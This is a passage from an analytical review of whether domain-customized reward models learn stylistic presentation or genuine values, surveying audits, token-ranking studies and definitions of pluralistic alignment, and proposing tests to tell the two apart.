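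The researchers' rules determined the "correct" choice in all 165,888 comparisons, and no person chose between the answers. Three annotators did check a sample of the answers for position and style, and found nearly all of them acceptable. But a real respondent who says God is unimportant might still prefer the more religious answer, or might care so much about brevity that the shorter answer should count as correct even if it conflicts with their values.

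### Changing presentation alone

Other experiments leave values out and test only whether a reward model's score changes with presentation when correctness stays the same. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models this way, including one that led a public ranking.

The test for length used school mathematics problems. Each had a wrong answer of about 184 words, a correct one of about 171, and a padded version of the correct one of about 477. A reward model that ignores padding should prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often whether or not the correct answer is padded, but none of the five models did. DeBERTa, an older model, favoured the padded answers, showing the bias toward length that people usually complain about. Several newer models favoured the concise answers, and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded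 correct one. Their developers had trained them on data chosen to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected.

To test how reward models respond to confidence, Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before some answers. A good reward model should score a correct answer higher without the phrase and a wrong answer higher with it, since a hesitant mistake misleads people less. All five models scored wrong answers higher without the phrase. When only the correct answer had the phrase, their accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%.

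This matters for fields such as science, where hedging is one of the most characteristic conventions. If a developer customizes such a model for scientists, the new labels have to overcome its existing penalty on hedging. Hedging is on the border between style and values, so the audit can't settle which of them the penalty reflects.

Fein and colleagues then tried to remove these preferences without retraining. A reward model represents each response as a long list of numbers, h, before turning it into a score. They averaged these lists over padded answers and over concise ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction of "length", p, scaled to a length of one. They then subtracted whatever part of each response's list lay along that direction:

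h_new = h − (p · h) p

The final score can no longer use that part. The method reduced the effects of length and hedging. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a broad test, fell from 70.1% to 69.3% with the length correction and stayed at 70.1% with the hedging correction. In these models, then, a preference for length or confidence is largely separable from the rest of the judgment. The same subtraction failed for a model's tendency to agree with the user, because it also removed agreement with users who were right.

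A similar test would work for a domain-customized reward model. An experimenter could take the same answers in academic and conversational wording, find the direction that separates the two versions, and remove it. If the model could then no longer identify the answers its field prefers, it had probably relied mostly on register. If it still could, the remaining preference must rest on something else, or on aspects of register that a single direction doesn't capture.

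Fein and colleagues also tested whether rewards favored particular models' writing. They measured how much more likely a response was under one language model than under a panel of others, and correlated this with the reward. The correlations averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, which explains roughly 1% of the variation in how responses ranked. For some individual models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, or 4 to 16% of the variation. This part of the study is correlational, so a model's responses could earn higher rewards because they are better as well as because they sound familiar.

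Yang and colleagues compared judges of emotion descriptions with and without access to the video clip, which such a judge ought to need. On pairs of similar length, a judge trained only on the text scored 65.6 and one with twelve video frames and sound scored 65.3. They also tested a simple predictor that used only the names of the two source models and the lengths of the descriptions. Swapping the names changed its choice in 45% of pairs, and swapping the lengths changed it in 32%.

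They also trained a reward model with separate parts for length, source and content, and penalised the content part for tracking either of the others. On its own, the text-only content part scored 50.5, about the same as guessing. The judges may still have learned something about emotions, because if better models write better descriptions, the penalty would also remove information about quality. No one reworded a description while keeping its meaning, so the audit shows a dependence on the source but not which features of its prose are responsible.

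Dialect requires the same kind of test, but the results need a different interpretation because a dialect, unlike a register, belongs to a community of speakers. *EVALUESTEER* cites Mire and colleagues (2025), who studied African American Language, on biases in reward models. If a reward model lowered an answer's score because it was in African American Language, the penalty would fall on a group of people. It would be a mistake to treat that as a harmless matter of taste, even though an analyst could classify it as an effect of presentation because the answer's meaning is the same.

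### Experiments with people

All of these results concern models, but evidence about what people prefer has to come from people. A reward model that follows style doesn't show that the people who labeled its data did so. The annotators might have chosen every answer for its principles, and the model might have learned to rely on a certain tone because it predicted their choices just as well. The Deep Value Benchmark simulates this situation. The user's values could explain every choice, but the model usually generalizes from something else.

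In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) ran one such experiment on vocabulary. They first compared the scientific writing of two versions of a Llama model, one before preference training and one after. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 uses per million words, and "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The later version had also been through other training, so the comparison alone couldn't show that human preferences caused the increases.

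They therefore had the later version write hundreds of abstracts from the same keywords, and paired abstracts of similar length, one with many of the favoured words and one with few. They left out "delve" and other words that people already associate with AI. The participants came from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, because technology companies often recruit annotators there. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 choices.

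People chose the abstract with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time, a score gap of only 0.10 in the Bradley-Terry model. Juzek and Ward argue that training on very many choices can turn such a slight preference into a conspicuous habit. Their result fits that explanation, but they didn't train a model on these choices to see whether the habit appeared. The two abstracts in a pair could also differ somewhat in content, since the model had written them separately.

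Juzek and Ward also point out that the people who label data and the people who use the finished model may have different expectations about words, which raises the question of whose register a reward model learns. Their experiment didn't compare the two groups or vary the position that a text took.

A direct test would have people from two fields choose among answers that combine each register with each stance. For the earlier question of whether box-office income is a good measure of a film's worth, a writer could prepare sober and breezy versions of both "yes" and "no". Suppose academics and managers chose as follows, with invented percentages and score gaps calculated from them.

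| Choice | Academics | Managers | Difference in score gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober over breezy, same position | 75% (+1.10) | 45% (−0.20) | 1.30 |
| "No" over "yes", same register | 60% (+0.41) | 40% (−0.41) | 0.81 |

Here the fields differ over both register and position, but more over register. An experiment that varied only the wording would have missed the disagreement about films.

The crossed design also includes pairs in which the two cues conflict. If the effects of register and stance add up, academics should choose a sober "yes" over a breezy "no" about 67% of the time, because the net effect in log-odds is 1.10 − 0.41 = 0.69. If they chose it only half the time, register would matter less to them when the sober answer takes a position they disagree with. Studies that change only the wording would then overstate how much register matters in cases where people's values differ.

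## Opinions and values found in trained reward models

That crossed design needs whole answers, which always have a register. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, removed most of the register by limiting the answer to one word. They gave ten open reward models the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every possible reply.

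This is feasible because a language model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, which include words, punctuation marks and scraps of computer code. Meta's Llama 3 models have about 128,000 tokens and Google's Gemma 2 models about 256,000. Scoring them all gives a complete ranking, so the researchers could inspect the highest- and lowest-scoring tokens without guessing which words would matter.

The results are some of the best evidence that reward models reflect values as well as stylistic preferences. "Love" and "freedom" are both short, common words, with no hedging, bullet points or sentence structure. If a model consistently scores one above the other, register is very unlikely to be the reason.

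### Both ends of the ranking

Two of the ten models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model gave its highest scores to forms of "love", followed by words like "wonder" and "hope". It also gave a high score to "sonder", the realisation that every passer-by has a life as vivid as one's own. The Llama model ranked "freedom" first, and "opportunity" and "discovery" highly.

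The Gemma-based model gave its lowest scores to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based model gave its lowest mostly to fragments of code. Both also gave very low scores to words for groups of people, such as "blacks" or "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suspect that these words occurred often in responses that annotators had rejected as unsafe. If so, the annotators may have been objecting to prejudice, but the models learned to give low scores to the words themselves, which works like a prejudice against those groups.

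For a comparison with human judgments, the researchers used EloEverything, a website where visitors choose which of two things, people or concepts they rank higher. They adapted the question to allow longer names and had the reward models score the site's more than 7,000 items. On average, a reward model and the visitors put roughly 65% of pairs in the same order, while two reward models agreed on roughly 78%. (These figures follow from average rank correlations, measured by Kendall's tau, of 0.29 and 0.55.)

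The visitors ranked the universe first, but its average rank among the models was 320th. "Unconditional love" ranked first in five models and "Sports bra" in one. "Black people" ranked about 203rd for the visitors and about 6,600th for the models. The site is a rough standard because its visitors are not a representative sample and they saw pictures, but a gap of more than 6,000 places is still hard to dismiss.

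### The style left in one word

Even one word has some presentation. These are scores from the Gemma-based model for the "greatest thing" question:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| "wonder" | 4.09 |
| "HOPE" | 4.16 |
| "love" | 4.34 |
| "LOVE" | 4.56 |
| "LOVE" between two pairs of asterisks | 9.05 |

Changing "love" to "wonder" lowers the model's score by 0.25 points, and putting "love" in capitals raises it by 0.22, so capital letters affect the score about as much as the choice between the two words. The asterisks, the Markdown code for bold type, add another 4.5 points. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the version with asterisks would be preferred to plain "LOVE" 99% of the time, compared with only 60% for "LOVE" over "HOPE".

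This comparison between style and values is unfair because Christian and colleagues found the version with asterisks by searching for short strings with the highest possible scores, whereas "love" and "hope" are both near the top of the list anyway. The same model scores "LOVE" and "murderers" about 14 points apart. As in the experiments on longer answers, whichever feature changes more will seem decisive.

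When the search allowed longer answers, tone was a factor again. Some of the highest-scoring strings contained emojis, and one ended with "Cheers friend!" Many were ungrammatical.

A high score can also partly reflect how familiar a word is. In five of the ten models, common words scored higher as answers to the "greatest thing" question even after the researchers controlled for how positive the words were. Some noncommittal replies, such as "depends", scored well as both the best thing ever and the worst, which resembles the PRISM participants' preference for neutral answers.

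The more serious limit is that a one-word answer can't include reasons for a position. People who think love is the greatest thing in the world can disagree about abortion. The method removes register, but it also removes nearly everything else in a field's answers, including the reasons that would show what a preference is about.

### Values inherited from the base model

In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) investigated why some models favoured love and others freedom. They used a psychological dictionary that sorts words into agency, which concerns individual goals ("success", "skills"), and communion, which concerns relationships ("friends", "love"). They then put 54 versions of the question to ten leading reward models, half asking for the best thing and half for the worst.

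Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and communion words lower. The pattern reversed for prompts about the worst thing, as it should if the scores reflect values. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43).

Both Gemma-based and Llama-based models favoured communion words over agency words, but to different degrees. In the ten highest-scoring tokens, Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

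A second dictionary, of moral terms, gave less convincing results. Llama-based models ranked words about authority higher than Gemma-based models did, both as answers to what the best thing is and as answers to what the worst thing is. They may therefore rank these words higher whatever the question. Only words about care clearly showed the expected reversal, in which the group that ranks them higher for one question ranks them lower for the other.

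Reward models start out as ordinary language models, so Christian and colleagues looked for the same difference there. For each token, they compared the probability q that a Llama model would give it as the answer with the probability p that a Gemma model would:

difference = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p)

The first factor keeps answers that neither model would give from dominating the measure. The second is positive when the Llama model is more likely than the Gemma model to give the answer. If the Llama model answered "freedom" 40% of the time and the Gemma model 10% (invented numbers), the result would be 0.25 × 1.39 = 0.35.

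"Freedom" was more Llama-like than "love" in all 21 pairings of models, which ranged from one billion to 70 billion parameters. In a comparison of two small models, the most Gemma-like token was the pair of asterisks for bold type, at −0.51, ahead of "Love" at −0.39. With larger Gemma models, "Love" was far ahead and the asterisks mattered little. A reward model's starting point can therefore include formatting tendencies as well as values, and which is more prominent depends on the model.

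The difference between agency and communion appeared in two small models before instruction tuning, which suggests that it came from their pretraining text.

### How much feedback it takes

Published reward models differ in both their training and their base model, so Christian and colleagues trained their own, using the same preference pairs and settings and varying only the base model. With about 77,000 pairs, the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models was widest at the start, narrowed during the first third of training, and then stayed roughly constant.

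In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from another collection, more data reduced the gap between the Llama-based and Gemma-based models, but it took roughly 100,000 pairs or more to mitigate it. A reward model built on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 favoured communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and its gap from the Llama-based model persisted at the largest amount of data. The gap also persisted between published Llama-based and Gemma-based models that another team had trained on more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method is designed to preserve the base model's ability to generate text, which may also help preserve its leanings.

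A value found in a reward model therefore need not have come from the people who gave the feedback. Comparing the model before and after training doesn't settle where the value came from either. During training on the same 77,000 pairs, scores rose for agency words such as "choice" in the Gemma-based model and for communion words such as "families" in the Llama-based model. An analyst who looked at only one of these models might conclude that the same annotators cared about individual choice or about family, depending on the model.

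A sounder comparison uses one base model and two sets of labels. Cheng and colleagues' models for four fields come close to this, because each set of four shared a base and a general stage of training. The base alone therefore can't explain a difference between the academic and business models in a set, though it could explain a value that all four share.

Christian and colleagues suggest that RLHF deals effectively with style and tone but leaves values from pretraining in place. Their experiments don't establish this, because the researchers didn't measure style during training, and the preference labels did change how the models ranked words about values. If the suggestion is right, the labels mainly taught the models style and tone, which would support a version of the claim that preferences are mostly style.

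### Political leanings without political feedback

Reward models can also acquire political leanings from data that contain no questions about politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) scored pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements with several open reward models, and all of the models favoured the left-leaning statements. The models in *EVALUESTEER* also leaned secular.

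Fulay and colleagues then trained reward models on datasets that distinguish true from false statements, and excluded explicitly political content. These models still gave higher rewards to left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases. This lean is unlikely to come from the annotators' political opinions, since the labels recorded truth. It could come from the base model, or from some feature of wording that true statements and left-leaning statements share. If it comes from wording, a preference about presentation would look like a political opinion.

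### Whose opinions a reward model matches

In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with demographic groups. One source was OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, with answers from 60 groups defined by features such as age, income, religion and region.

A reward model doesn't fill in surveys, so Elle had each model score every answer option and turned the scores into percentages:

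share of option A = e^(score of A) / sum of e^(score) over all options

If three options score 2, 1 and 0, their shares are 67%, 24% and 9%. The comparison then measures how close these shares are to those of a group of people. A result of 1 means the two distributions match perfectly, and 0 means they are as far apart as possible.

How well reward models matched respondents overall varied mostly by model, with scores from 0.732 to 0.930 on questions from PRISM. But the groups they matched better were largely the same. When the groups in OpinionQA were ranked by how well each model matched them, the average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.67. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

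That is surprising given the left-leaning scores that Fulay and colleagues found. The two studies used different questions and partly different models, but the conversion to percentages may also contribute to the difference. If the three scores above were 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the ranking would be the same, but the shares would be 37%, 33% and 30%. A model with such closely spaced scores will seem to match any group whose members are divided, even if it favours an answer that few of them would defend. Groups with more extreme political ideologies were among the worst matches, which fits this explanation because their members probably agree with each other more.

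Elle's results are therefore good evidence that reward models score opinions unequally, but weaker evidence about whose opinions those scores reflect. Tests of stereotypes are easier to interpret because their options are labeled. Some models gave higher scores to the stereotyped answer and others to the answer "unknown", and no pattern was common to all seven.

Elle also tested whether a prompt could make a model's scores resemble a particular group's opinions. One prompt gave a short self-description, such as "I was born as a female." Another told the model to answer as a member of the group, and a third included a survey question and answer that identified the group. The effect sizes were small (0.086, 0.148 and 0.064, respectively), and most models matched the group better without a prompt.

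The reward models in *EVALUESTEER* could still use information about a person's values when the prompt stated the relevant values outright. A person's sex or income is a much weaker guide to what they think of a particular policy. The models in Elle's study are also old now, since most of the data date from the third quarter of 2024.

### Feedback from different groups

Unlike these audits, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) varied who gave the feedback. Each of the 1,095 participants, recruited in the United States and Germany, rated five responses to prompts about gender. The ratings covered toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness.

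The responses came from a language model without safety filtering. For some responses, the researchers told the model to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person, or to focus on equality. Several of these instructions specify a value, unlike the four roles in DSP.

People's ratings differed by group. Men had 18% lower odds than women of giving a higher toxicity rating. For emotional awareness, conservatives had 27% higher odds than liberals of giving a higher rating, and Black participants had 44% higher odds than White participants. But liberals and conservatives didn't differ detectably in their toxicity ratings, although one might expect them to disagree about answers that defend patriarchy.

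Ali and colleagues then trained separate language models on each group's ratings. They used direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model. They did this with seven base models and pooled the results. GPT-4o-mini scored each response's toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether the response was emotionally aware.

| Comparison | Measure | Difference |
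|---|---|---|
| Liberals' feedback minus conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' feedback minus Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Women's feedback minus men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| All toxicity ratings minus no training | Toxicity | −0.242 |
| All toxicity ratings minus majority vote | Toxicity | −0.084 |

The first three rows show that it matters whose feedback a model learns from. The comparison avoids the problem of inherited values because both groups' models started from the same bases. The differences were statistically significant but small. The difference between women's and men's feedback is about a seventh of the total effect of training on toxicity ratings. Keeping every rating instead of taking a majority vote made more than twice as much difference as the raters' gender.

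People in the same group also often disagreed, so a model trained on "women's feedback" learned from conflicting ratings. Agreement on toxicity within each group ranged from 0.33 to 0.44 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

The differences between the models are partly about tone and partly about safety. The study defined toxicity as rude, disrespectful or threatening language, or language that attacks particular groups. Rudeness is close to tone, but a threat involves more than wording. Emotional awareness meant correctly identifying and considering the user's emotions, which can affect both how an answer sounds and what it covers. The study can't show a difference of opinion, because nobody tested whether the liberals' and conservatives' models took different positions on gender.

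Even the difference in emotional awareness depends on GPT-4o-mini's standard. Conservatives had rated the original responses *higher* on emotional awareness, but models trained on their ratings scored lower. Perhaps conservatives were more lenient, so their ratings gave the models less to learn from. Or perhaps they recognise emotional awareness in different kinds of answers, and their models improved in ways that GPT-4o-mini's scores didn't reflect. Two human experts checked 50 responses and agreed with the automated scores 85% of the time, but that doesn't show whether conservative participants would have agreed.

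### Searching a field's reward model for values

These studies show that reward models learn more than style. None of them examined a reward model customized to a professional field, so they don't show how much values matter compared with presentation in data from those fields. Nobody appears to have run a token search on the DSP models, though it would be simple to do.

One could compare how the academic and business models rank answers to "What, in one word, makes a film worth seeing?" If the business model ranked "revenue" much higher, the difference might reflect values. It might also reflect vocabulary, because the manager's answers probably contain "revenue" more often than the researcher's.

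Asking for the worst reason to see a film would help distinguish these explanations. If "revenue" rose in the business model's ranking for both the best and the worst reason, the model would probably just be favouring business words. If it rose for the best reason and fell for the worst, that would be stronger evidence of a value, although the value might be ChatGPT's idea of what managers care about.

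The next step would be to rewrite one longer answer from the researcher's voice into the manager's, and compare the change in each model's score with the difference between its scores for "revenue" and a word such as "insight". If changing the voice moved the scores by five points and changing the word moved them by half a point, the models' scores would reflect values, but those values would rarely determine which of two ordinary answers scored higher.

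## What this means for claims of pluralistic alignment

A chatbot trained on the scores of a reward model like that would mostly learn the field's style, even though the reward model itself would have learned something about the field's values. Whether such a chatbot is pluralistic depends on the definition. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) defines three forms of pluralism. An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. A steerable model can faithfully reflect a particular perspective. A distributionally pluralistic model gives each answer as often as a given population does.

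*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, illustrates three kinds of pluralism with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. An Overton-pluralistic response covers the main positions: expand them widely, expand them with exemptions, or keep things as they are. A steerable model, told to put people with limited mobility first, works out what follows from that priority. A distributionally pluralistic model recommends a wide expansion half the time if half the residents want one.

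### What would count as evidence

For Overton pluralism, an answer is reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying people, grouping their answers, filtering out the unreasonable ones, and checking which of the rest a model's response includes. Wu and Bodhwani divide the result into two scores:

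coverage = supported views in the response / all supported views

validity = supported views in the response / all views in the response

If people support five views, and a response presents three of those plus one that nobody holds, its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. Without the validity score, a model could do well by inventing opinions.

Researchers have begun to build such tests. *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026) describes PluralEval, which compares responses with the opinions people expressed in real discussions. Training can also aim directly at coverage of different views, as *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) does with a single small model.

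Accuracy on domain preferences is not evidence of this form of pluralism, because a reward model can pick the right answer from a pair even if neither answer contains more than one view. Four versions of one opinion, in the voices of DSP's researcher, manager, poet and talk-show host, would still count as one view. A neutral tone is not a substitute for coverage either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) reports a moderate negative correlation between scores on one measure of coverage and political neutrality.

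Domain accuracy comes closer to being evidence of steerability, since choosing a field is a way of steering. But Wu and Bodhwani require steering to bring a model's responses closer to independent evidence about the group, and not just to change them:

improvement = D(ordinary responses, group's responses) − D(steered responses, group's responses)

Here D is the distance between two distributions of answers. If steering a model toward academics reduces D between its answers and those of real academics from 0.30 to 0.20, the improvement is 0.10. If the steered model sounds more academic but gives the same answers as before, the improvement is zero. Nobody can calculate the improvement from DSP, because the dataset contains no answers by academics.

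Even so, Sorensen and colleagues allow a model to be steerable toward many kinds of attributes, so a model that reliably adopts the researcher's voice is steerable in that respect. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses one method to steer models by moral concerns such as care and authority, and by properties of answers such as verbosity and complexity. The paper calls both pluralistic alignment. This fits the definition, but readers can't tell from the label alone whether a system adapts to people's morals or to how long they like their answers.

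Accuracy is also a better guide to the policy behind a model's decisions in some fields than in others. In *Whose Alignment?*, Weller and Barkett (2026) had five language models judge 600 credit applicants, half of whom the historical data classed as good risks. GPT-5.4-mini approved 68% of the applicants and DeepSeek-v3.2 only 5.5%, yet their accuracies were similar, at 48.3% and 52.5%. Both were close to guessing, so neither had learned the lender's policy. In human-rights court cases, by contrast, models whose weighting of the facts was closer to the court's were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.85.

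*Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026) gives more direct evidence of steering toward values. The researchers started with 152 Americans' answers to a standard questionnaire about Schwartz's values, which measured each person's values separately from any taste in chatbot answers. Models then gave advice on dilemmas in which values conflict, and a language model rated how strongly each response expressed each value. The researchers correlated the ranking of values in each response with the ranking in the person's profile.

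| What the model received | Correlation with the person's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| The full value profile | 0.29 |
| Only the values most relevant to the dilemma | 0.37 |
| The same, plus training on those values | 0.52 |

Demographic details made no difference, which is a reason to be cautious about using a group label as a stand-in for values. The researchers also asked people to rate responses from the version without extra training, so that changes in style would be less likely to affect the ratings. People saw the targeted values more strongly than in ordinary responses, by 0.19 points on a six-point scale, and saw no change in the other values, so there was a small effect on values.

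Distributional pluralism needs data on how often people in a population give each answer, and a close overall match isn't enough. In one of Wu and Bodhwani's hypothetical cases, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model gives those answers 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. Only 10% of the probability is misplaced, but the model never gives the third answer. In another case, one group chooses an option 80% of the time and a second group of equal size chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two rates still matches the overall average exactly.

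DSP can't support a claim of pluralistic alignment, because it has exactly one preferred answer per field for each question and so doesn't capture disagreement among academics in the same field. Training on preferences may also make a model less distributionally pluralistic. When Sorensen and colleagues compared several older models before and after alignment training, the trained versions were nearly always further from the answers people gave in surveys. For Gemma 7B and American respondents, the distance rose from 0.36 to 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1.

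### The disputed inference

Ma and colleagues describe reward models as a central mechanism for "capturing diverse human values". Applied to customized models, the reasoning behind such claims seems to be:

1. Groups prefer different responses.
2. A customized reward model predicts which responses each group prefers.
3. So the model has captured the groups' values.

The conclusion needs a third premise, that the model could not have predicted the preferences so well without learning the values. That premise is false if presentation is enough to predict the choices.

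One can put this in terms of probability. A result supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under the first:

P(81% accuracy, if the model learned values) / P(81% accuracy, if it learned the voice)

If a model that learned only the voice is as likely to reach 81% accuracy as one that learned the values, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the result shouldn't change anyone's mind about which the model learned. Someone who already thought voice was four times as likely an explanation as values should still think so. The model may have learned the values, but its accuracy isn't evidence that it did.

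Neither DSP nor the subreddit votes directly show two groups preferring different responses, which is the first step in supporting a claim of pluralistic alignment. The preferences in DSP did not come from any group of people, and different subreddits never vote on the same pair of comments.

A defender might answer that the style expresses the value, as when a scientist hedges because she cares about certainty. That could support the conclusion if the model passed a substitution test, but a model that rewards only the word "may" has learned only a sign of the value. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a pattern that predicts choices well isn't necessarily a stable value. They recommend testing it on new questions and checking with people before calling it a value.

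### Values that never reach the annotator

Before introducing the Community Alignment dataset, *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* measured how often the available answers leave out values that people hold. Its researchers surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, using everyday requests such as writing help and travel recommendations. For each request, they prepared responses at opposite ends of a value scale, plus a balanced one. Most requests used *EVALUESTEER*'s two scales, traditional to secular and security to self-expression.

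People's choices varied widely on both scales within every country. When 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their responses leaned toward secular values and self-expression. Only 41% of the people surveyed scored within the range the models covered.

This affects preference data because developers usually sample a few responses from a model and ask people to choose. In 60 to 80% of cases, four sampled responses included none that leaned toward tradition, or none that leaned toward security. Making the sampling more random didn't reliably help, since it varies the wording more than the values. If someone writes that they are struggling with a loss and would like an answer that draws on their faith, but all four responses are secular, the label will record only which secular answer they disliked least.

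The remedy was the prompt "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." When the models wrote the four responses together, the share of sets containing a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share containing a security-minded one rose from 30% to 53%. The prompt doesn't mention these values, so the models can evidently express them but don't by default.

The researchers then tested whether models could learn from the more varied responses. They took questions from PRISM, had GPT-4o choose the response that better fitted a given value, and trained models on those choices. With ordinary sampling, the trained models beat the originals on that value only about as often as chance, even though the responses came from 21 models. With the new prompt and a single model, they won roughly 70 to 90% of the time. Because GPT-4o made the choices, this shows what models can learn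 from a dataset, not what people want. In the first turn of the real dataset, human annotators chose among three responses from the new method and one default response.

A narrow range of responses can therefore make preferences look more stylistic than they are, but a contested subject doesn't guarantee that the best answers will vary. *Rethinking Diversity-Preserving RL for Pluralistic Alignment* found that high-scoring answers to moral questions were often more alike than the subject would suggest, at least under current scoring rubrics. Whatever the topic, researchers have to measure how much both the responses and the preferences vary.

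### What Personalized RewardBench measures

Personalized RewardBench, Ma and colleagues' benchmark, avoids the worst problem of DSP because its preferences come from what real users said they wanted. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers to each of its 2,830 questions. The best reward model got 72 to 76% of the pairs right, depending on the topic, without any information about the user, and 98 to 99% when it could see the list of points the user wanted. That model was also Gemini 3 Flash, which may have had an advantage in judging its own writing.

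The gap of more than 20 points is a fair measure of how much a model gains from knowing what the user wants. The 76% is more surprising, and Ma and colleagues explain it by an overlap between personal wishes and common sense. For example, most people with a problem at work would want advice on talking to their supervisor, so a model can choose correctly without knowing anything about the individual.

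Each question in the benchmark also comes from a different user, so no two users judge the same pair of answers, and the data include no case where one user prefers an answer that another rejects. Users with identical values but different questions could have produced the whole dataset. The benchmark usefully tests whether a model can fit its coverage to a person's needs, but it doesn't test whether the model can represent people who disagree.

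High accuracy may not lead to better answers. Ma and colleagues used six reward models to guide a small chatbot and ranked the reward models by how well the chatbot's answers met users' needs. The correlation with the benchmark's ranking was 0.26 when the reward model chose the best of 16 answers, and 0.37 when it was used to train the chatbot. Both correlations are low, though higher than those of two earlier benchmarks. The least accurate reward model produced the second-best chatbot with both methods.

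### Adapting style alone

If customized models mostly learn presentation, developers could accept this and offer it as a service. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (Gârbacea, 2026) makes the general case for adapting models to individuals. At first the paper treats the task, the user's expertise, and their values and culture as layers of one signal, which averaging destroys. An expert wants precise terms and little background, while a novice wants links to familiar ideas. A preference for answers that admit uncertainty may reflect humility about knowledge. On this view register is not superficial, because an explanation that suits one reader can be incomprehensible to another.

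Fair access can also depend on register and style. Gârbacea argues that health information must suit a patient's literacy and culture. Adults in Georgia understood a consent document better when it was simplified with shorter sentences, a change that didn't require matching their politics.

The paper calls it "clearly appropriate" for developers to adapt style, tone, length, format and register, because these mainly affect the user. It says value-laden topics require safeguards such as transparency and user control, while facts and safety should be the same for everyone. Adapting to values could trap people in filter bubbles, or leave their present opinions fixed because they are never challenged. Poole and Jahanbakhsh add that advice in line with someone's values is likely to be more persuasive to that person, whoever gives it and for whatever purpose. Movva and colleagues got only a small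 gain from personalizing layout alone, but doing so carries less risk than adapting to values.

Tone and factual claims can't always be separated. Gârbacea would allow changes to tone but not to factual claims, yet replacing "may improve sleep" with "improves sleep" changes both. She also warns that a system can infer political views or health conditions from apparently innocent tastes in communication, so a record of someone's style preferences isn't harmless.

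A more basic objection is that a system can change its voice for every user while keeping a single set of judgments. Imagine that the grieving user from the earlier example is religious and the chatbot has learned to sound like a kindly priest. It gently and solemnly tells the user that healing takes time and that a support group may help, but it never mentions faith. A secular user gets the same advice in a brisker tone. Both might feel that the chatbot understands people like them, and an evaluation based on their ratings might score it as pluralistic, even though it offers only one view of how to deal with grief.

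This could be worse than obvious uniformity. Users who get the same bland answer as everyone else can at least suspect that it wasn't tailored to them. A familiar voice may make them less suspicious, though none of the experiments on style tested this. Gârbacea cites research in which extensive use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. If chatbots do influence opinion in this way, varying their style wouldn't make that influence more diverse.

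Both objections are good reasons to describe the service accurately, as adaptation of style, but not to deny people plain language or short answers. A developer could also combine it with Overton pluralism, giving every user the same range of reasonable views in the register that suits them. The priestly chatbot and the brisk one would then each mention both prayer and support groups. This would serve people with different values without guessing what those values are.

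### A reporting standard

Wu and Bodhwani propose a minimum standard for reporting pluralistic alignment. Researchers should state which form of pluralism they claim, whose preferences define success, how they collected the judgments and candidate responses, how they obtained the model's answers, and which measure tests the claim. For subgroups, they should also report sample sizes and uncertainty.

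That standard doesn't ask whether the preferences concern values or wording. For a reward model customized to a field or community, four more results would answer this:

- **A presentation-only baseline.** This is the register baseline with length and layout added.
- **Pairs matched for register.** Only the position differs between the two answers.
- **Pairs matched for stance.** Only the register differs between the two answers.
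- **Conflicting cues.** One answer takes the field's usual position in an unfamiliar register, and the other takes the opposite position in the field's own register.

Members of the field should judge the last three sets too, since a model that follows register isn't misrepresenting people who do the same. Suppose two academic reward models both score 81% on ordinary test pairs, and the presentation-only baseline scores 78%. On the other pairs, they and a group of academics choose as follows (the numbers are invented):

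| Choice | Academics | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Academic position, same register | 75% | 52% | 74% |
| Academic register, same position | 60% | 90% | 62% |
| Academic position over academic register, in conflict | 67% | 11% | 64% |

Ordinary accuracy can't distinguish the two models. Model A has learned to recognise academic prose but has learned almost nothing about what academics think. Model B has learned both and gives each about as much weight as academics do. Only Model B's developers could reasonably say that it represents academics' views, and only on the kinds of question they tested.

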